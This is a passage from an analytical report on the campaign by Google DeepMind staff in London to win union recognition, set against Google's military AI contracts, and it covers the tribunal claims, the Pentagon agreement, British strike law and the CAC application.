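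He then distributed more flyers and posters, and his employment ended in autumn 2025. Foxglove says Google dismissed him in October, while Computer Weekly gives September. Google may have made the decision in September and put it into effect in October, but neither source says so. "Google fired me for stating the obvious," he said in a statement. He has not made his name public.

Google says he resigned. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Computer Weekly that his version "does not accurately reflect the facts" and declined to comment further, except to say that Google would not dismiss anyone for sharing opinions or engaging in constructive debate in line with its policies. Google could still argue that the flyers and posters fell outside those policies, in which case the assurance would not cover him.

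The engineer has brought a claim in an employment tribunal, the British court for workplace disputes, on three grounds:

- *Unfair dismissal.* If Google shows that he resigned, he can still win on this ground, but he would have to prove that a serious breach of contract by Google drove him out.
- *Discrimination because of belief.* British equality law protects philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones, and he relies on the belief that no one should be complicit in war crimes. Google might accept that the law protects this belief and argue that it objected only to the way he spread it.
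- *Whistleblowing.* He says that he was alerting colleagues and management to Google's failure to meet a legal obligation to prevent genocide.

On the whistleblowing ground, Google can reply that it had no duty to prevent genocide, because the Genocide Convention of 1948 places that duty on states. But a whistleblower in Britain can be wrong about the law, as long as he reasonably believed that his information tended to show a breach and that disclosing it was in the public interest. The law also mainly protects people who take their concerns to their employer or to an official body, so any emails the employee sent to management could matter more than the flyers he gave to colleagues.

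His lawyer, Michael Newman of Leigh Day, expects the case to show how far the law protects employees who speak out about military use of their employer's products. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026. Until the tribunal hears evidence, both why he left Google and whether Google dismissed him remain in dispute.

### The dismissals of 2024 in the United States

DeepMind staff who considered protesting in 2025 knew what had happened to colleagues in America. On 16 April 2024, a month before the date on the DeepMind letter, Google employees held sit-ins against Nimbus at offices in New York, Seattle and Sunnyvale, California. Google dismissed 28 people, as Christy recalled in the Reuters report on the union drive. The Verge Today puts the total at more than 50, which probably includes people Google dismissed in the following weeks.

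Google justified these dismissals by citing the protesters' conduct. NDTV's *Google DeepMind UK Workers To Unionise Over AI Sales* quotes a spokesperson's statement that "physically impeding other employees' work and preventing them from accessing our facilities" was a clear violation of Google's policies. The spokesperson added that protesters had refused several requests to leave before the police removed them.

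Skaf, one of the New York protesters and an employee of 15 years, gives a different account in a lawsuit, saying that the group there "peacefully distributed leaflets" and gave speeches. Her employment ended the day after the sit-in. On 29 July 2026 a federal judge, Jesse Furman, allowed part of her case to go ahead and dismissed the rest, according to Reason's *Retaliation Lawsuit Against Google by Ex-Employee Who Engaged in Anti-Israel Protests* (2026). At this stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they could support a legal claim, so the ruling does not mean her account is correct.

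Skaf's complaint describes restrictions on internal discussion much like those Liguori reported in London. On 12 October 2023, Google's internal moderators advised staff to avoid discussing events in Israel and Palestine. That December, according to the complaint, they left up a colleague's message that "Israel will prevail", apparently because it predated the advice. They then removed Skaf's post that "Palestine will prevail" and temporarily banned her from the platform. Applying a rule only to new posts is defensible, but here it meant that only the pro-Israel message stayed up.

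Google dismissed the American staff over sit-ins, but it has not publicly accused the London engineer of occupying an office or obstructing colleagues, and neither Foxglove nor Computer Weekly mentions him doing either. If the tribunal finds that Google did dismiss him, the company will need a different justification from the one it gave for the American dismissals.

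## The claim for recognition in 2026

The London drive had begun mainly over Google's business with the Israeli military. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reported on 5 May that Google had agreed the week before to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". By then the organisers also wanted Google to stop supplying the American military, and they were ready to formally request recognition.

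### The Pentagon agreement

Under terms like these, the customer can use the technology for any lawful purpose, and the supplier gives up much of its say over acceptable use. Critics warned that the deal could open the way to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, with few enforceable limits. According to Nolan, OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia accepted similar contracts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused. The Pentagon then told the armed forces and defence contractors to stop using its products and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a decision that Anthropic challenged in court. Google's managers therefore had a recent example of how the Pentagon might respond if they refused.

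A Google spokesperson defended the agreement to Gizmodo by listing work the company does for government agencies, such as logistics, cybersecurity, translation for diplomats and fleet maintenance. The spokesperson added that Google remained committed to a consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight".

This statement is much weaker than the pledge Google dropped in 2025. It does not cover surveillance of people outside the United States, including the staff in London, and it accepts autonomous weapons if the oversight is "appropriate", a word Google did not define. It also sets out only Google's own position and does not bind the Pentagon.

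Alliance News reported that more than 600 Google employees had urged the company not to sign. Management went ahead, as it had after the DeepMind letter of 2024 and the petition of 2025.

### The members' vote and the letter of 5 May

Around the same time, the Communication Workers Union asked its members at DeepMind whether to seek recognition, and 98% voted yes. The union wrote on 20 May that the vote had taken place "earlier this month". Since the letter requesting recognition went out on 5 May, voting must have ended in the first days of the month and may well have started in April.

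Neither the union's release nor Nolan's report includes the turnout or the number of votes, so the 98% is hard to interpret. It could represent 98 votes out of 100 or 294 out of 300. People who have joined a union usually want their employer to recognise it, so a lopsided result was likely whatever the turnout. The union said that "unprecedented numbers" of DeepMind employees had joined in the preceding months, but gave no figure.

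Headlines saying that DeepMind workers had "voted to unionise" made the event sound larger than it was. Fortune later updated Nolan's article with Google's denial and more detail on who had voted.

John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology workers, wrote the letter to management, asking Google to recognise the CWU and Unite jointly and giving it the statutory 10 working days to answer. His tone was conciliatory, and he hoped that "recourse to the statutory procedure will not prove necessary", according to Computer Weekly. He was blunter in public, telling Fortune that staff were well placed to demand that their employer "stop circling the ethical drain of military-industrial contracts".

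### The demands and the reach of a recognition order

The CWU announced on the day of the letter that the main demand was an end to the use of Google AI by Israel and the US military (Alliance News, *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use*, 2026). Staff also wanted the old pledge back, an independent ethics oversight body, and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. A further demand, for assurances about automation, does not appear in the union's May release. Two anonymous employees who support the union told Steinhorn that staff should organise now, before companies can claim that AI can replace researchers too.

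An order from the CAC would compel Google to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. Measured against that, the demands come out as follows:

| Demand | Would a recognition order oblige Google to bargain over it? |
|---|---|
| End Israeli and US military use | No |
| Restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance | No |
| Create an independent ethics body | No |
| Let individuals refuse work on moral grounds | No, though Google could agree to write such a right into contracts |
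| Give assurances on automation | Only where automation affects pay, hours or holidays |

Recognition would help most with the demand on automation, because a separate legal duty requires employers to consult a recognised union before mass redundancies, although they don't need its consent.

The right to refuse looks like the easiest demand for Google to grant, because the company could do so without losing a customer, but it is difficult to define at a laboratory that builds general-purpose models. An engineer can decline to join a project for an army, but work that improves Gemini improves it for every customer, including the Pentagon. A right that covered only named military projects would therefore leave out most of the work that troubles the objectors.

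Google's managers have used the legal limit as an argument against the union. Steinhorn's sources say that DeepMind first told staff that unions were undemocratic, then switched to the point about pay and hours when that failed. Her account relies on the two union supporters and Sofia Liguori, the engineer who resigned in October. The site that published it belongs to The Worker Agency, a communications firm that works on labour campaigns. Still, Google said much the same publicly in May.

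The unions do not dispute the law. In their petition for the whole of Google UK, they ask to bargain only on "pay, hours & holidays". The common questions on the campaign page Unite published in 2024 include whether this is "too limiting". In its recruitment material for Google staff, Unite correctly says that a recognised union can also "raise other issues of collective interest", but the employer can say no.

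Supporters inside DeepMind are counting on less formal influence. One researcher told Nolan that staff could regain it through a "seat at the table", perhaps in ethics reviews, deployment decisions or even on Alphabet's board. The researcher also said that employees' leverage had never been very direct, and had always come from making controversial projects too much trouble to continue. On this view, recognition is useful because it gives staff an organisation that management has to meet regularly. It is unclear whether that would be enough to change Google's position on a Pentagon contract, given what happened to Anthropic.

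### Google's refusal and the talks at Acas

Google answered on 19 May, the tenth working day after the letter. It declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered to meet them through Acas. The next day a spokesperson confirmed this to Reuters, calling the meeting "a standard next step" and praising the "direct dialogue" Google already had with employees.

The CWU's announcement of the offer said that workers were about to enter recognition talks, "an historic first", and put the refusal in the fourth paragraph. Reuters gave more weight to the refusal, and noted that the offer would delay any attempt to force recognition. The unions had little choice but to accept, because they would have lost the right to apply to the CAC if they had turned down an offer of talks.

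The 20 working days for talks ended on 17 June, but the first meeting took place only in July. Either the two sides extended the period or they carried on talking after it ended. They had not reached an agreement by November.

Some accounts describe the talks as stalled, while Google has presented the process as routine. Both can be true. Employers commonly offer conciliation when they refuse recognition, and Acas cannot impose a settlement, so a company can take part in good faith and still concede nothing. Whether Google was delaying deliberately is less clear, because the talks gave both managers and unions several more months to win over staff.

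### Research strikes and the law

In May the CWU also described a wider campaign that would include in-person protests and "research strikes", in which staff would stay in their jobs but withhold work that would significantly improve core products such as Gemini. The tactic suits a laboratory because a few months without new ideas could set Gemini back against its competitors, even though Google's cloud customers would notice nothing on the first day. Researchers would also find a research strike easier to join than a walkout, since they would still be at their desks.

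It has practical weaknesses. Nobody can easily tell a researcher who is withholding a good idea from one who has none. Organisers therefore could not be sure who was taking part, and Google would struggle to tell how much it was losing. If managers did identify the participants, they could refuse to accept partial work and stop paying them.

The law treats a research strike like other industrial action. An employee who strikes or deliberately withholds part of the job usually breaks the employment contract. A union that calls on members to do this is inducing them to break their contracts, for which an employer could normally sue. The Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 protects the union on two main conditions: the action must concern a trade dispute, and the members called out must first have approved it in a secret ballot. Without this protection, Google could ask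 a judge to stop the strike before it began. The vote of spring 2026 would not count as the required ballot, because it was about recognition. Recognition is not a condition, so a union can strike lawfully against an employer that refuses to deal with it.

A trade dispute must be between workers and their own employer and relate "wholly or mainly" to subjects listed in the Act. These include terms of employment, the duties of a job, dismissals and union recognition. An employer's choice of customers is not on the list.

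The Court of Appeal dealt with a similar problem in *BBC v Hearn* in 1977. A broadcasting union had threatened to stop the FA Cup final from reaching viewers in South Africa, in protest at apartheid. The court ruled that this was not a trade dispute. But Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that it might have become one if the union had asked for a contract term allowing staff to opt out of such broadcasts.

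That is very close to the DeepMind demand for a right to refuse work, which makes it the best legal basis for a strike over military contracts, though not a safe one. In 1982 the House of Lords warned in *Universe Tankships* that a union cannot turn an unrelated quarrel into a trade dispute just by insisting on a new contract term. Parliament tightened the definition of a trade dispute the same year by adding the words "wholly or mainly". In *Mercury v Scott-Garner* (1983), the Court of Appeal then held that telephone engineers, whose union was a predecessor of the CWU, were mainly opposing government policy when they refused to connect a private competitor to the network, even though they also feared for their jobs.

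A judge would therefore look for the real reason for a strike at DeepMind, and Google would certainly quote the CWU's public statement that staff want to end military use by Israel and the United States. A strike for recognition would be much safer legally, since the Act names recognition, and a strike over job losses from automation would probably qualify if the threat was real. The organisers' strongest legal grounds for a strike thus differ from the reason most of them joined.

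Staff who acted without the union would be taking a greater risk, because union members who take part in unofficial action generally lose the right to claim unfair dismissal, while the law protects those who join a lawful official strike. Employees can protest outside the office in their own time without a ballot, but the engineer with the flyers is now arguing in a tribunal about how much protest is allowed inside the building.

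A strike does not seem close. Liguori told Steinhorn that AI companies could not withstand one because their models need constant maintenance, but added, "I'm not saying we are close to a strike." Steinhorn's other sources also believe that researchers are too scarce for Google to replace easily, but they worry about automation, which suggests that this advantage may not last.

### Liguori's resignation and the lifetime clause

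Liguori's departure brought the dispute more attention than anything since the May letter. Biddle (2026) reported on 21 October, in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she had left over the company's current military contracts rather than speculative fears of an AI apocalypse. According to Steinhorn, Liguori believed that DeepMind's contracts did not require enough human oversight of the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, which automation can compress into seconds.

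When she resigned, Liguori also made public the employment agreement DeepMind used for its researchers. Its non-disparagement clause bars them from sharing negative opinions about DeepMind for the rest of their lives. "Criticism is not disparagement," Liguori told Steinhorn. She says she looked into other leading AI laboratories and found none with a clause this restrictive.

By early November her former colleagues were complaining too, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). Google responded that it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new recruits, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind*. Researchers wanted Google to amend the old agreements as well.

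They had good reason to ask, because Google's assurance about former employees does not protect current staff, and a company can drop a policy of not enforcing a clause while the clause remains in the contract. British law already overrides any term that would prevent a worker from making a protected whistleblowing disclosure. But an opinion about a customer, such as the view that Google should not supply an army, will often fall outside that protection. The clause therefore covers much of what a union supporter might want to tell a journalist, and may be one reason so many of the staff quoted in the press are anonymous.

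On 1 December Steinhorn reported that the company was looking to amend existing contracts retroactively. If it does, staff will have won a concession through publicity, without recognition or a strike. Her sources think the bad press has also made managers "timid" about opposing the union.

### Prospect's access agreement

On 2 November the union Prospect announced its access agreement with Google. *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* (Kelly, 2026) presented the deal as one of a run of successes for the union at technology companies. According to Law360's *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules*, Prospect secured it just days after new rules on workplace access took effect. This timing suggests that the deal owed more to the rules than to the union's momentum. Under the rules, a union that an employer turns away can ask the CAC to impose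 access, so Google gave up little by agreeing.

The agreement is separate from the claim by the CWU and Unite, but it means employees at King's Cross may now hear from Prospect, which is not part of the DeepMind campaign. Anyone who joins Prospect instead will not count towards the other two unions' membership.

### The application and the expected ballot

The CWU and Unite applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) on 12 November, according to Bot Mutiny's account of WIRED's reporting. The union had predicted in May that talks would lead to "a formal ballot of staff in the coming months", and Steinhorn wrote in December of an "upcoming union election". Both statements were premature, because a panel must first decide whether to accept the application and then settle the bargaining unit, according to the CAC's annual report. The decision on acceptance would normally be due around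 the end of November, though the panel can take longer. News coverage up to early December mentions neither a decision nor a ballot date.

The number of people the claim covers is also uncertain. Computer Weekly reported "at least 1,000" and the CWU said "over 1,000", both of which are consistent with Steinhorn's 1,200. With 1,200 people, the unions would need 120 members instead of 100, which makes little practical difference.

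A dispute over the boundaries of the unit could matter far more. Google employs about 7,000 people in Britain, and if it persuaded the panel that DeepMind should not be a separate unit, the unions might need as many as 700 members for the claim to proceed. They would also have to win over thousands of employees outside the laboratory, where the unions have campaigned on layoffs, pay and performance reviews.
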